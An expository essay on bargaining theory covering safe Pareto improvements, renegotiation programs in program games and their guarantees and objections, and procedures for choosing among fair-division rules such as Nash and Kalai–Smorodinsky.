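In one example, two countries called Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each appoints a representative, who raises an army and then either demands the desert or holds back. If only one country demands the desert, it gets a payoff of 2 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 1. If both demand it, they fight a devastating war. The countries trust their representatives' judgment more than their own, and they can't say how likely a war is.

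They can still remove the danger by changing the instructions. Each country tells its representative to raise no army and to treat a clash between two unarmed claimants as if it were as bad as the war. The representatives then face the same choice with the options relabeled, so they should choose the same way. If both would have demanded the desert before, both still do, but the result is a harmless stand-off. In every other case, the countries get what they would have got anyway. Each instruction must apply only if the other country gives the same one, because otherwise one side could send an army against an unarmed neighbor.

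More formally, let Π(*G*) be the outcome that the representatives reach in a game *G*. A new game *G*′ is a safe Pareto improvement on *G* if

each side's payoff from Π(*G*′) ≥ its payoff from Π(*G*), with certainty.

The certainty comes from two assumptions about the representatives. They never choose an action if another would serve them better whatever the other side does, and they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. Neither assumption requires anyone to estimate probabilities.

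Requiring certainty that neither side will be worse off rules out some changes that would benefit both on average. Suppose the representatives are equally likely to reach an outcome that gives the two sides 4 and 0 or one that gives them 0 and 4, and that an outcome of 3 each is also available. Each side averages 2, so both would gain on average by settling for 3. But the side that would have got 4 would lose 1, so the change isn't safe. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no safe improvement achieves 3 each in this game, because both lopsided outcomes are already efficient. Safe improvements can only reduce waste, so they also can't turn a 99–1 split of the pie into an even one.

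In a more flexible version, the representatives choose between labels, and the countries decide beforehand which outcome each pair of labels will lead to. The countries can then replace each wasteful outcome directly, for example with a lottery over efficient ones. This also makes improvements much easier to find. When the instructions can use only the game's own actions, deciding whether an improvement exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every large game. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, develop a variant based on commitments that others can verify after the fact.)

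A game can have many safe improvements, and the two sides may prefer different ones. Suppose the countries could also agree that Aliceland will annex the desert peacefully whenever both demand it. Aliceland prefers this to the stand-off, but Bobbesia doesn't. If each country insists on its own version, neither takes effect and war is possible again. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. They say a country can still benefit by accepting whatever safe improvement the other side wants, as long as no further safe improvement is possible. They also say that in a symmetric game, a symmetric improvement may be the natural choice.

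However, a country that accepts any proposal has the same weakness as the fully accommodating program, because the other side could propose to take the whole prize after every clash.

### A program that renegotiates

DiGiovanni and colleagues apply the idea to program games. Each principal acts on its own beliefs, as in any subjective equilibrium, so the researchers have to show that each would choose a safe improvement without first agreeing on it with the other side.

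They start with a renegotiation program. Its principal first picks a default program, which is whatever it would otherwise have submitted, and then wraps it in these instructions:

```
if other_program is a renegotiation program:
    outcome = what the two default programs would do against each other
    if my_proposal(outcome) == other_proposal(outcome):
        play my part of the proposal
    else:
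        play my part of outcome
else:
    run my default program against other_program
```

The proposal is a function that takes any outcome and returns one that is at least as good for both sides. If the default programs reach an efficient deal, it changes nobody's payoff. If they clash, it can replace the outcome with one that is better for both. In the Scheduling Game, suppose the defaults are "always Slot 1" and "always Slot 2", and both principals propose replacing any failure to meet with a meeting in Slot 3. The programs predict that the defaults would choose different slots, check that the proposals match, and choose Slot 3, so each principal gets 1 instead of 0.

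Willingness to renegotiate does not weaken a principal's bargaining position. Against any program the other side might submit, the wrapped program does at least as well for its principal as the bare default. If the two programs agree on a proposal, both principals get at least as much as they would have without renegotiating, and otherwise the wrapped program does what the default would have done. A principal who prefers to renegotiate when it makes no difference to its expected payoff will therefore always do it.

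This argument assumes that when two programs fail to renegotiate, the other side's program responds to a wrapped program exactly as it would to the bare default. DiGiovanni and colleagues find it implausible that anyone would respond differently, but programs that compare texts do so automatically. If B submits a bare copy-checker for a 60–40 split and A submits the same copy-checker inside a wrapper, B's program finds a mismatch and demands 100. The flexible program in the Scheduling Game has the same flaw if we take its code literally. Principals can satisfy the assumption only if they expect programs that respond to the default inside the wrapper when renegotiation fails.

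### Sets of acceptable outcomes

The two proposals also have to be identical, which brings back the selection problem. Slot 3 is an obvious but inefficient compromise. If the programs can use joint lotteries, they can mix Slots 1 and 2 in any proportion, and an even mix gives each principal 2 on average. But if principal 1 proposes a mix that favors Slot 1 and principal 2 proposes one that favors Slot 2, the programs go back to their defaults and both principals get nothing.

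DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program accept a set of outcomes instead of just one. If the two sets overlap, the programs play an outcome from the overlap.

Suppose principal 1 thinks that principal 2 will probably insist on Slot 2, but might accept anything. Principal 1 can submit a program that accepts every outcome worth at most 1 to principal 2. These include Slot 1, which is worth 3 to principal 1 and 1 to principal 2, and many worse outcomes. If principal 2's program accepts anything, the best outcome both programs accept is Slot 1, and principal 1 gets 3. If principal 2's program accepts only outcomes worth at most 1 to principal 1, the best outcome both accept is worth 1 to each principal. With a single proposal, principal 1 would have to choose between holding out for 3 and securing 1.

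The same method reduces the loss when demands over the pie clash. Suppose the pie is 100, A's program demands 60 and B's demands 55. Because these demands clash, A's program accepts any outcome that gives B at most 40, and B's accepts any outcome that gives A at most 45. The best outcome that both accept gives A 45 and B 40. Each side gets what it would have got by conceding to the other's demand, and only 15 is wasted.

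But a fallback this generous changes what the principals should demand. Under these rules, A gets the smaller of its own demand and what B's demand leaves. Asking for more can never reduce A's payoff, so A may as well demand 100, and so may B. If B demands 100 while A still demands 60, B gets 40 and A gets nothing. B would have gotten nothing without the fallback, so A has rewarded B for bargaining as hard as possible. If both demand 100, both get nothing even with the fallback.

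A program can safely offer a fallback only if the other side doesn't gain by refusing a deal and getting the fallback instead. This is why DiGiovanni and colleagues prove only a modest guarantee.

### Why the sets depend on the other program

A fixed set can also be costly for the principal who offers it. Suppose that after a failed meeting, principal 1's program accepts only outcomes worth at most 0.5 to principal 2. Its principal wonders whether to add the outcome that pays 1 each. The answer depends on what the other program accepts:

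- If principal 2's program accepts only outcomes worth at most 1 to principal 1, the programs would otherwise settle on payoffs of 1 and 0.5. Adding the new outcome raises principal 2 to 1 and costs principal 1 nothing.
- If principal 2's program accepts anything, the programs would otherwise settle on 1.5 and 0.5, which is a coin toss between Slot 1 and no meeting. With the new outcome in the overlap, they might settle on 1 each instead, and principal 1 would lose 0.5.

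Principal 1 wants to add the outcome in the first case and leave it out in the second. It can do so if its set depends on the other program's rule for choosing a set. The result is what DiGiovanni and colleagues call conditional set-valued renegotiation:

```
if other_program is a program of this kind:
    outcome = what the two default programs would do against each other
    my_set = what I accept, given outcome and the other program's rule
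    other_set = what it accepts, given outcome and my rule
    overlap = outcomes in both my_set and other_set
    if overlap is not empty:
        outcome = select(overlap)
    play my part of outcome
else:
    run my default program against other_program
```

As elsewhere in the theory of program games, the authors assume that these calculations always end.

The function `select` picks one point when the overlap contains several. Both programs must use the same function, and it must always pick a point that is efficient within the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that choosing this function creates no new bargaining problem, because a principal can offset an unfavorable function by changing its own set.

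The function must also be transitive, meaning that if every point added to the overlap is at least as good for both sides as the function's old choice, then its new choice must be too. Otherwise, a principal might add harmless points to its set and end up with an outcome it likes less.

### The guarantee

How much can a principal safely add to its set? The answer uses a pair of payoffs called the Pareto meet minimum, a term that DiGiovanni and colleagues take from the economist Matthew Rabin. It gives each side the least that it receives in any efficient outcome:

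(lowest payoff to A in any efficient outcome, lowest payoff to B in any efficient outcome).

At the Pareto meet minimum, each side gets what it would get by giving in completely. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are Slot 1, Slot 2 and the lotteries between them. Among these, principal 1 does worst at Slot 2 and principal 2 at Slot 1, and each gets 1 in its worst case. The Pareto meet minimum is therefore (1, 1), and Slot 3 gives the same payoffs.

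Rabin found that players who talk before they play are guaranteed these payoffs if each knows the other's strategy, but can get less if their beliefs may be wrong. Subjective equilibrium is closer to the second case, so the principals need more than talk to guarantee these payoffs. Renegotiation between programs is meant to provide that guarantee.

Each principal starts from the outcome that the two programs would otherwise reach, including any renegotiation they already do. It then adds certain improvements on that outcome to its set. For principal 1, these are all the outcomes in which

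- principal 2 gets exactly what it would otherwise have got, or its Pareto meet minimum if that is higher,
- principal 1 gets at least what it would otherwise have got, and at least its own Pareto meet minimum.

DiGiovanni and colleagues call this collection principal 1's Pareto meet projection. It raises principal 2's payoff only to what principal 2 would get by conceding fully. If the programs would otherwise fail to coordinate in the Scheduling Game, principal 1's projection contains the outcomes that give principal 2 exactly 1 and principal 1 anything from 1 to 3. Principal 2's projection is the same with the roles reversed, so the only point in both is (1, 1).

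Their main result, Theorem 3, concerns any subjective equilibrium in which at least one principal gets less than its Pareto meet minimum. If both principals add their projections, their programs are still best given the same beliefs, and both principals now get at least their Pareto meet minimum. The theorem has four conditions:

1. The principals can choose from a continuous range of outcomes, which joint lotteries make possible.
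2. Both programs use the same transitive selection function.
3. Programs that never renegotiate respond to a renegotiating program as they would to its default.
4. Each principal is certain that adding its projection won't make the other program withdraw any outcome that it would have accepted. The other program may respond only by accepting more of the projection.

The proof first treats every program as a renegotiation program because, by the third condition, a program that never renegotiates is equivalent to one whose set is always empty. If a program that A thinks B might submit accepts nothing in A's projection, adding the projection changes nothing. If it accepts part of the projection, the overlap gains only points that are at least as good for both sides as the old result. By transitivity, the new result is then at least as good for A. So adding the projection never hurts A against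 any program that A considers possible, and therefore doesn't hurt A on average.

The same argument applies to B. Once both have added their projections, the result cannot fall below the guarantee. If it did, the two projections would share a point that meets the guarantee, and the programs would have moved to that point.

This shows only that a principal loses nothing by adding the projection. To conclude that principals will add it, DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that a principal who expects the same payoff either way prefers the larger set.

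### Why the guarantee goes no further

Principal 1 could lose by also accepting an even mix of Slots 1 and 2, which gives each principal 2. Principal 2's program might otherwise accept Slot 1, which gives principal 1 the full 3. If principal 2 can get 2 from the even mix, it has a reason to stop accepting Slot 1, and principal 1 would then get 2 instead of 3. The projection avoids this particular incentive because it contains nothing that is better for principal 2 and worse for principal 1 than the outcome they would otherwise reach.

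More rounds of renegotiation don't solve the problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider programs that renegotiate a fixed number of times, each time improving on the last result for both sides. If each principal believes that the other will eventually concede almost everything, both offer as little as they can in every round while they wait. Both gain a little each time, but they finish only slightly above the Pareto meet minimum.

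This can provably happen in any game where the sides can't both have their favorite outcome, under some technical conditions on the feasible payoffs. For any margin, however small, some subjective equilibrium leaves both principals within that margin of the guarantee, even though their beliefs satisfy the conditions of Theorem 3. In the Scheduling Game, they can end up with barely more than 1 each, about half of what the even mix would give them.

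### Where the guarantee helps

In the plain pie, the guarantee does not protect a principal from ending up with nothing. The efficient outcomes include the splits that give one side all 100, so each side's lowest efficient payoff is 0, the same as its payoff from a clash.

The guarantee improves on a clash only if the clash is worse than giving in completely. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024), in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a shorter account of the same theory, illustrate this with a game called Costly War. Aliceland and Bobbesia now have a territory worth 100 to divide. They can agree on any split, and if they don't agree, they fight a war that costs each of them 50. Taking that as the net result, war pays −50 to each side. Full concession pays 0, so the guarantee saves each side 50. (If each country also expected to win half the territory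 in the war, it would break even and the guarantee would again add nothing.)

The table applies the definition to these games and to several from earlier sections. It allows joint lotteries in every game.

| Base game | Payoffs from a clash | Pareto meet minimum | Gain from the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling Game | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 each |
| Custody game (3 to the side that gets the child, 2 to the other) | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2 each |
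| Costly War | −50, −50 | 0, 0 | 50 each |
| Pie of 100; no deal pays 0 and 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | None |
| Pie of 100; no deal pays 30 and 10 | 30, 10 | 0, 0 | None |
| Pie of 100 with a grab option, when both grab | 20, 20 | 0, 0 | None |

The most extreme efficient deals determine how much each side is guaranteed. Suppose the two sides could divide the pie only 60–40 or 40–60, or by a lottery between the two. Neither could then get less than 40 from an efficient deal, so the guarantee would rise from 0 to 40 each. If 100–0 and 0–100 splits were also allowed, the guarantee would fall back to 0, even if nobody expected to use them.

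Costly War also shows why the fallback stops at full concession. Macé and colleagues first describe a simple version in which each country bargains exactly as before but commits to replacing the war with a better fallback if the other names the same one. This leaves both countries better off if the talks fail and makes no difference if they succeed.

Suppose the fallback gave each side 20, perhaps by dividing part of the territory and leaving the rest idle. Bobbesia would then refuse any deal that gave it less than 20, including a share of 15 that it would have accepted to avoid war. With a fallback of 0, it still prefers 15 to failure. In the footnotes to his 2026 research agenda, DiGiovanni gives the rough intuition behind the result, which is that an agent doesn't create a perverse incentive for the other side if it never offers that side more than it would get by conceding everything.

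### Finnveden's objection

The researcher Lukas Finnveden found a weakness in this reasoning. As DiGiovanni reports it, the program in the paper offers the fallback to any opponent that runs the same kind of renegotiation algorithm, however aggressively the opponent uses it. An opponent therefore has little to lose by bargaining harder.

The Scheduling Game shows how this could happen. Suppose principal 1's program holds out for Slot 1, and principal 2's program would accept it because the alternative is no meeting. Principal 1 gets 3 and principal 2 gets 1. Now suppose principal 1 adds its projection. The projection depends on the outcome the programs would reach without it, so principal 2 can change it by refusing Slot 1. Without the projection, there would then be no meeting, and principal 1's set would include the outcome that pays 1 each.

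Principal 2 therefore gets 1 whether its program accepts Slot 1 or refuses it, but refusing might win it Slot 2 if principal 1's program turns out to concede more than expected. If principal 2 refuses for this reason, principal 1's payoff falls from 3 to 1, and principal 1 would have done better without the projection.

The objection doesn't refute Theorem 3, whose fourth condition rules out this response. But it gives principals a good reason to doubt that condition, and without the condition the theorem doesn't show that they would choose to offer the fallback. Macé and his co-authors called the assumptions about beliefs "mild" in 2024, but in July 2026 they revised the online version of their account to call them "arguably strong".

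The proposed repair makes the fallback conditional. Principal 1's program would work out which outcomes principal 2's program would have accepted without the fallback, and would offer the fallback only if principal 2's program still accepts all of them. In the example, a program that withdraws its acceptance of Slot 1 because of the fallback would lose the fallback and get 0, so it could no longer withdraw without loss.

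DiGiovanni says the paper's algorithm should be reworked along these lines. The change seems straightforward to him, but he says the researchers still need to confirm that it makes sense formally. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists several newer posts from 2026 on safe Pareto improvements, but no corrected version of the paper.

### Demands that rise because a fallback exists

The repair deals with a program that bargains harder when it sees a fallback, but not with a principal who expects a fallback and submits a tougher program from the start. If principal 2's program refuses Slot 1 against every opponent, with or without a fallback, it passes the test and still collects 1.

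Costly War shows how expecting a fallback can raise demands. Suppose Bobbesia is sure that Aliceland will accept an even split, and thinks there is a probability *q* that Aliceland will also give in to a demand for 90. If failure means war, demanding 90 is worthwhile when

90*q* − 50(1 − *q*) > 50, which means *q* > 5/7, or about 71%.

If failure means a fallback of 0, the condition is 90*q* > 50, so *q* only has to exceed 5/9, or about 56%. If Bobbesia puts *q* at 65%, it would ask for half when it fears war but for 90 when it expects the fallback. Aliceland, which would have received 50, now gets 10 if it gives in and 0 if it doesn't. The fallback is still safe by the formal definition, because it makes neither side worse off once both have chosen their default programs. But Aliceland is worse off than it would be without the fallback, because the fallback changed which default Bobbesia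 chose.

DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take more risks. He expects agents to take part in a safe improvement only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to demand more, and he gives two ways to make that condition precise:

- Under *participation independence*, an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if the other side had not taken part.
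- Under *foreknowledge independence*, an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part.

If Bobbesia writes a demand for 90 into its program, it meets the first standard, because the program demands 90 whether or not Aliceland's program renegotiates. It fails the second, because Bobbesia would have asked for 50 if it had known that failure meant war. The renegotiation programs in the paper always meet the first standard, because the principals choose independently and the wrapper leaves the default's demands unchanged. Meeting that standard, together with the assumptions about beliefs, is enough for the theorem. DiGiovanni reports that some researchers think the second standard matters too, although the exact argument is less clear.

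The agenda, published in April 2026, also lists other assumptions that need work. One is that nobody punishes renegotiation. Opponents who refuse to renegotiate at all might violate it by bargaining harder against any program that renegotiates. A conditional fallback gives them no reason not to, because they would never receive it. Such an opponent might deliberately ignore the details of the other program, because reacting to them could make it exploitable, and respond only to the program's offer to renegotiate.

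The argument for Theorem 3 also assumes that both sides commit at the same time. If one side can announce its program first, its choice can influence what the other side submits. The theorem's comparison misses this effect because it holds the other side's program fixed. Macé and colleagues note that a similar problem arises if a principal treats its own choice as evidence about what the other will choose. According to DiGiovanni, unpublished work suggests that the core argument survives without simultaneous commitment, but this needs more careful checking.

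The theory also requires each side to verify how the other's program would have responded to programs that nobody submitted, because the conditional fallback compares what the other program accepts with what it would have accepted otherwise. For AI systems that are hard to analyze this closely, DiGiovanni suggests that a surrogate goal might be easier to verify. An agent would build a successor that cares about a new goal as well as the original one, so that others threaten the new goal instead. If they carried out such a threat, the original goal would be unharmed. Other parties would need to check only that the successor has the new goal and that its developer has left the bargaining to it. He argues that this probably works only if the agent adopts the surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments. If the demands come first, whoever sets them knows that threats will fall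 on the surrogate goal and so has less reason to keep the demands low.

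## Does adopting a fair-division rule end the dispute or move it?

A fallback limits the losses when demands clash, but the principals still have to decide what to demand. If both wrote the same fair-division rule into their programs, the programs would make matching demands in every bargaining problem, and nobody would need to haggle over shares. But economists have proposed many such rules, and different rules can give different divisions.

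### Three rules and one problem

Suppose the feasible payoffs fill the quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (0, 40), (20, 40) and (100, 0), with A's payoff written first, and both sides get 0 without a deal. The efficient deals lie on the segment from (20, 40) to (100, 0). Along it, B loses 1 for every 2 that A gains, so when A gets *x*, B gets 50 − *x*/2.

The Nash rule, which maximises the product of the gains, picks (50, 25).

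Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule in 1975, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get in any acceptable deal. Here A could get at most 100 and B at most 40, so B's payoff must be 0.4 times A's. Solving 0.4*x* = 50 − *x*/2 gives A about 55.6 and B about 22.2, which is 55.6% of each side's maximum.

The egalitarian rule, which Kalai proposed in 1977, follows what Salamanca Lugo calls the principle of equal gains. Setting *x* = 50 − *x*/2 gives each side about 33.3.

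| Rule | What it equalises or maximises | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal fractions of each side's best payoff | 55.6 | 22.2 |
| Nash | Largest product of gains | 50 | 25 |
| Egalitarian | Equal gains | 33.3 | 33.3 |

A can make a respectable case for Kalai–Smorodinsky. Without the corner at (20, 40), the feasible set would be a triangle, and both that rule and Nash's would pick (50, 20). The corner makes better deals possible. Nash's rule gives all of the improvement to B, while Kalai–Smorodinsky gives some of it to A. The general property, called monotonicity, is that new options never hurt a side if they leave the other side's best payoff unchanged.

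B can reply that Kalai–Smorodinsky depends on deals nobody expects to make. Suppose an outside obstacle rules out every deal that gives A more than 60. Neither side was proposing such a deal, and the Nash rule still picks (50, 25). But A's best possible payoff has dropped from 100 to 60, so Kalai–Smorodinsky now picks about (42.9, 28.6). The sides therefore have a reason under Kalai–Smorodinsky to argue about which extreme deals count as possible.

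Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* compares rules that meet Nash's conditions on efficiency, symmetry and units of payoff. Of these, only the Nash rule is independent of options nobody chose, and only the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is monotonic. Two principals can therefore accept all three of Nash's conditions listed here and still disagree about whether to add independence or monotonicity.

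The egalitarian rule isn't standard, because its result depends on the units used for each side's gains. If we double all of B's numbers, which changes nothing about what B wants, the rule picks (50, 50). In the old units that is (50, 25), the Nash outcome. Anyone who adopts the rule must first settle how to compare one side's gains with the other's, and B gets more when its gains are scored with smaller numbers.

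### Programs loyal to different rules

Suppose each principal picks whichever of these rules it prefers and submits a program that demands its share under that rule. If A picks Kalai–Smorodinsky and B picks Nash, A's program demands 55.6 and B's demands 25. But if A gets 55.6, B can get at most 22.2, so the demands are incompatible and both principals get nothing.

| | B uses Kalai–Smorodinsky | B uses Nash | B uses egalitarian |
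|---|---|---|---|
| **A uses Kalai–Smorodinsky** | 55.6, 22.2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses Nash** | 50, 22.2 | 50, 25 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses egalitarian** | 33.3, 22.2 | 33.3, 25 | 33.3, 33.3 |

This is a Nash demand game with only three demands per side. All three matching pairs are equilibria, because a principal who switches to a greedier rule causes a clash and one who switches to a more generous rule gets less. Letting the programs read each other doesn't change this, because A's program can see which rule B's program uses but still has to insist or give way.

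The dispute over which rule to use is smaller than a dispute over the whole pie. If the principals consider only Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky and randomise between them, in equilibrium A insists on Kalai–Smorodinsky one time in nine and B insists on Nash one time in ten. They clash about 1% of the time, and each principal's expected payoff equals what it would get under the rule it likes less. If they add the egalitarian rule and both randomise over all three, they clash about 12% of the time. A's expected payoff falls from 50 to 33.3, while B's stays at 22.2.

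Steinerberger (2026), in *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem*, measures how much two rules can differ, for several pairs of rules. He rescales every problem so that each side's best payoff is 1, then takes the straight-line distance between the outcomes that the two rules pick. For Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky, the distance is at most about 0.37. (In the example above, it is about 0.09.) The largest gap occurs in a problem with corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (½, 1) and (1, 0), where the Nash rule gives player 2 its best payoff and Kalai–Smorodinsky gives each side two thirds. Even there, player 2 would lose only a third of its payoff by accepting the other side's rule, whereas it would lose all of it in a clash.

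Other rules are further apart. A rule that maximises the sum of the rescaled payoffs can pick a division about 0.71 from both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky divisions, because it can give one side everything for a tiny gain in the total. The size of the dispute therefore depends on which rules the principals take seriously.

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal for agents with different ideas of fairness, B's program can accept a demand for 55.6 slightly less than 90% of the time. A then expects just under 50, so A gains nothing by demanding more than the 50 that B considers fair.

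The principals could try to guess the same rule, but they might still choose different ones. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) considers reasoners who must coordinate without any contact, and argues that a rule economists have already found is more likely to occur to others too, especially if it follows from plausible conditions. That is a reason to ignore obscure rules, but the two popular candidates the paper goes on to examine are Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky, which conflict, as shown above.

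It could help more if the principals adopted a rule before learning who would be in A's position and who in B's, with equal chances of each. Each principal would then expect 38.9 under Kalai–Smorodinsky, 37.5 under Nash and 33.3 under the egalitarian rule, so they would agree on how to rank the three. A rule that maximises the sum of the two payoffs would be better still for both, because it picks (100, 0), which gives each an expected 50. In the program game, though, the principals already know their positions, and whoever is in B's position would reject that rule.

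### Applying the rules again after a clash

The economist van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, turned the choice of rule into a game with a way out of the deadlock. Each side supports a rule, and the procedure works as follows:

1. Apply both rules to the current feasible set. Each side demands the payoff that its own rule gives it.
2. Remove every outcome that gives either side more than it has just demanded.
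3. Apply both rules to the smaller set, and keep going.

The reasoning behind the second step is that if a side considers 55.6 its fair share, it has little reason to object to losing the chance of 70.

Suppose A supports Kalai–Smorodinsky and B supports Nash. A demands 55.6 and B demands 25, so the procedure removes everything above those amounts. The point (50, 25) survives. Since the Nash rule ignores the loss of options it didn't choose, it picks the same point again and B still demands 25. Kalai–Smorodinsky, however, responds to the new maximums. They were 100 and 40 and are now 55.6 and 25, so the rule asks for B's payoff to be 0.45 times A's instead of 0.4 times. A's demand falls to 52.6. The next rounds bring it down to 51.3 and then 50.6:

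| Round | Best payoffs still available (A, B) | A's demand | B's demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 40 | 55.6 | 25 |
| 2 | 55.6, 25 | 52.6 | 25 |
| 3 | 52.6, 25 | 51.3 | 25 |
| 4 | 51.3, 25 | 50.6 | 25 |

In each round, the ratio of B's payoff to A's moves halfway towards 0.5, so A's demand approaches 50. A ends up with the Nash outcome and gains nothing by supporting a different rule. If both sides had supported Kalai–Smorodinsky, B would have got 22.2 and could have raised that to 25 by switching to Nash, so Kalai–Smorodinsky is not an equilibrium in this problem.

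No other rule would have given A more against B's Nash rule. As long as A demands at least 50, the point (50, 25) stays in the set and B keeps demanding 25, so A gets at most 50. If A demands less than 50, the procedure removes everything above that demand, so A gets less. Supporting Nash also protects A, for the same reason. Van Damme proved that, among the rules he admitted, only the Nash rule is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem.

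Whether the procedure stalls depends partly on which rules are admitted. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* covers rules that are efficient, symmetric, unaffected by the units of payoff, and risk-sensitive, meaning that a side never does worse because its opponent has become more averse to risk. The egalitarian rule fails the condition on units. If B could support it anyway while A supported Nash, A would demand 50 and B 33.3. Removing options that a rule didn't choose doesn't change its choice under either rule, so neither demand would ever move and the procedure would stall. Similarly, if A could support a lopsided version of the Nash rule that maximises *x*² · *y*, it would demand 66.7 in every round. Symmetry excludes that rule, but a principal who wants 66.7 would probably dispute the symmetry requirement.

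Two programs could run the whole procedure before making a demand, since each can read which rule the other supports. But both principals must submit programs that run it. If A submits a constant program that demands 60, B can do no better than take the remaining 20, whatever van Damme's theorem implies about rules.

### Procedures that favor other rules

Economists have changed van Damme's procedure in several ways, some of which keep its conclusion. *A note on van Damme's mechanism* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1999) points out that the original can produce an inefficient outcome. In the three-rule problem, suppose A supports Nash and B supports Kalai–Smorodinsky, so each supports the rule that is better for the other. A demands 50 and B demands 22.2. These demands are compatible, and the procedure removes the better deals, including the one that would give B 25. Naeve-Steinweg's modified version avoids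 this inefficiency and still favors Nash.

Trockel (2002) also supports the Nash rule, with a procedure that admits every rule and works for any number of players. This answers the complaint about van Damme's restricted list, but it makes the result depend more on the procedure. In a single problem, players who can choose any rule can in effect make any demand, and the plain demand game doesn't favor any efficient split over another. The procedure must therefore single out the Nash outcome through the way it handles conflicting choices.

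Other changes favor other rules. According to *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003), the economist Youngsub Chun modified van Damme's procedure so that only the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is optimal in the sense that the Nash rule was in the original. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1997) then modified Chun's version so that only the egalitarian rule is an equilibrium in every problem.

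*The Averaging Mechanism* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1997) describes a step-by-step procedure in which each side does best by supporting the rule that gives it everything. In the three-rule problem, A supports (100, 0) and B supports (0, 40). The average, (50, 20), is still wasteful, so it becomes the new starting point. From there, A can get at most 60 and B at most 25. Averaging (60, 20) and (50, 25) gives (55, 22.5), which is efficient. Economists call the result the discrete Raiffa rule.

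| Procedure | Rule it leads to | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chun's version | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 55.6 | 22.2 |
| Averaging | Discrete Raiffa | 55 | 22.5 |
| van Damme's original | Nash | 50 | 25 |
| Naeve-Steinweg's change to Chun's version | Egalitarian | 33.3 | 33.3 |

A principal who can work out this table will care as much about the choice of procedure as about the choice of rule. A would propose Chun's version, B would propose the version that leads to equal gains, and they would again need a way to choose between them.

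A further problem with procedures that aim at compromise is that they reward a side for supporting a more extreme rule, which van Damme's procedure was designed to prevent. *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) improves the disagreement point at each stage until it reaches an efficient outcome. In a simple version, the new disagreement point gives each side the smaller of the two amounts that the competing rules assign to it. If A supports Kalai–Smorodinsky and B supports Nash, the new point is (50, 22.2). From there, both rules pick (52.8, 23.6), halfway between the original proposals, and the dispute is over. But if B supports the egalitarian rule instead, the new point is (33.3, 22.2), and B ends up with at least 27.8 instead of 23.6.

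Small details of a negotiation can have the same effect as a change of rule. *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014) describes a mechanism in which the players make claims and may end the talks with a take-it-or-leave-it offer. It leads to the Nash outcome if the players can't revise their claims and to the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome if they can revise them freely. In *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems* (Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza, 2012), sides that hold two opposite versions of egalitarianism reach the Nash outcome through a process of concessions.

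So many procedures are available that finding one that leads to a given rule is weak evidence for that rule. *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (2018) notes that economists already have a general method for building such procedures for a broad class of rules. In *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026), Echenique and Núñez propose a compromise rule and a new procedure that leads to it, in which the players take turns offering each other sets of alternatives to choose from.

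A social norm might settle which rule the principals use. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, asks which division a society could most easily sustain as a norm when people can impose a different one at a cost. Depending on how the costs of breaking the norm work, this may be the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution or an equal split of the money. Two principals from a society with such a norm could predict each other's rule without negotiating over it, but a program game on its own contains no such norm.

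### When agreeing on a rule is easy

DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that one choice of rule need not cause a dispute. Their renegotiation programs use a shared function, `select`, to pick an outcome when the two sides' sets of acceptable outcomes overlap. A fair-division rule can serve as `select`. The Nash product, for example, meets their requirement of transitivity because any added outcome that is at least as good for both sides as the old choice has at least as large a product, so an outcome that was rejected before can't be chosen now.

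The appendix to their paper proves that the function doesn't limit what the principals can achieve, even though a principal might be expected to fight for a favorable one. Suppose one function picks outcome *o* from the overlap of any two acceptable sets. If both sets are replaced with a set that contains only *o*, the overlap is *o* alone, and every other function has to pick it too. Any result that is possible under one function is therefore possible under all of them.

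To show how the principals could agree on a function, DiGiovanni and colleagues suppose that each submits a program for every possible function. One principal then names a function, and the other accepts or rejects it. If the other rejects it, the default programs decide the outcome. A principal who expects the same results under every function has no reason to reject the one proposed. DiGiovanni and colleagues compare the choice to picking a programming language, where everyone must use the same one but nobody needs to care which.

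Suppose that in the three-rule problem the defaults clash at (0, 0) and both programs accept any improvement. The Nash function picks (50, 25), and the Kalai–Smorodinsky function picks (55.6, 22.2). If the principals have settled on Kalai–Smorodinsky, B can still get the Nash division by refusing every outcome that gives A more than 80. A's best payoff among the outcomes both accept is then 80 and B's is still 40, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky function picks (50, 25).

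B can go further and refuse everything that gives A more than 50, in which case the same function picks about (38.5, 30.8). A can trim its own set in reply by refusing outcomes that are too good for B. If A refuses to let B have more than 20 and B refuses to let A have more than 50, the programs settle on (50, 20), although B could have had 25 without A getting any less.

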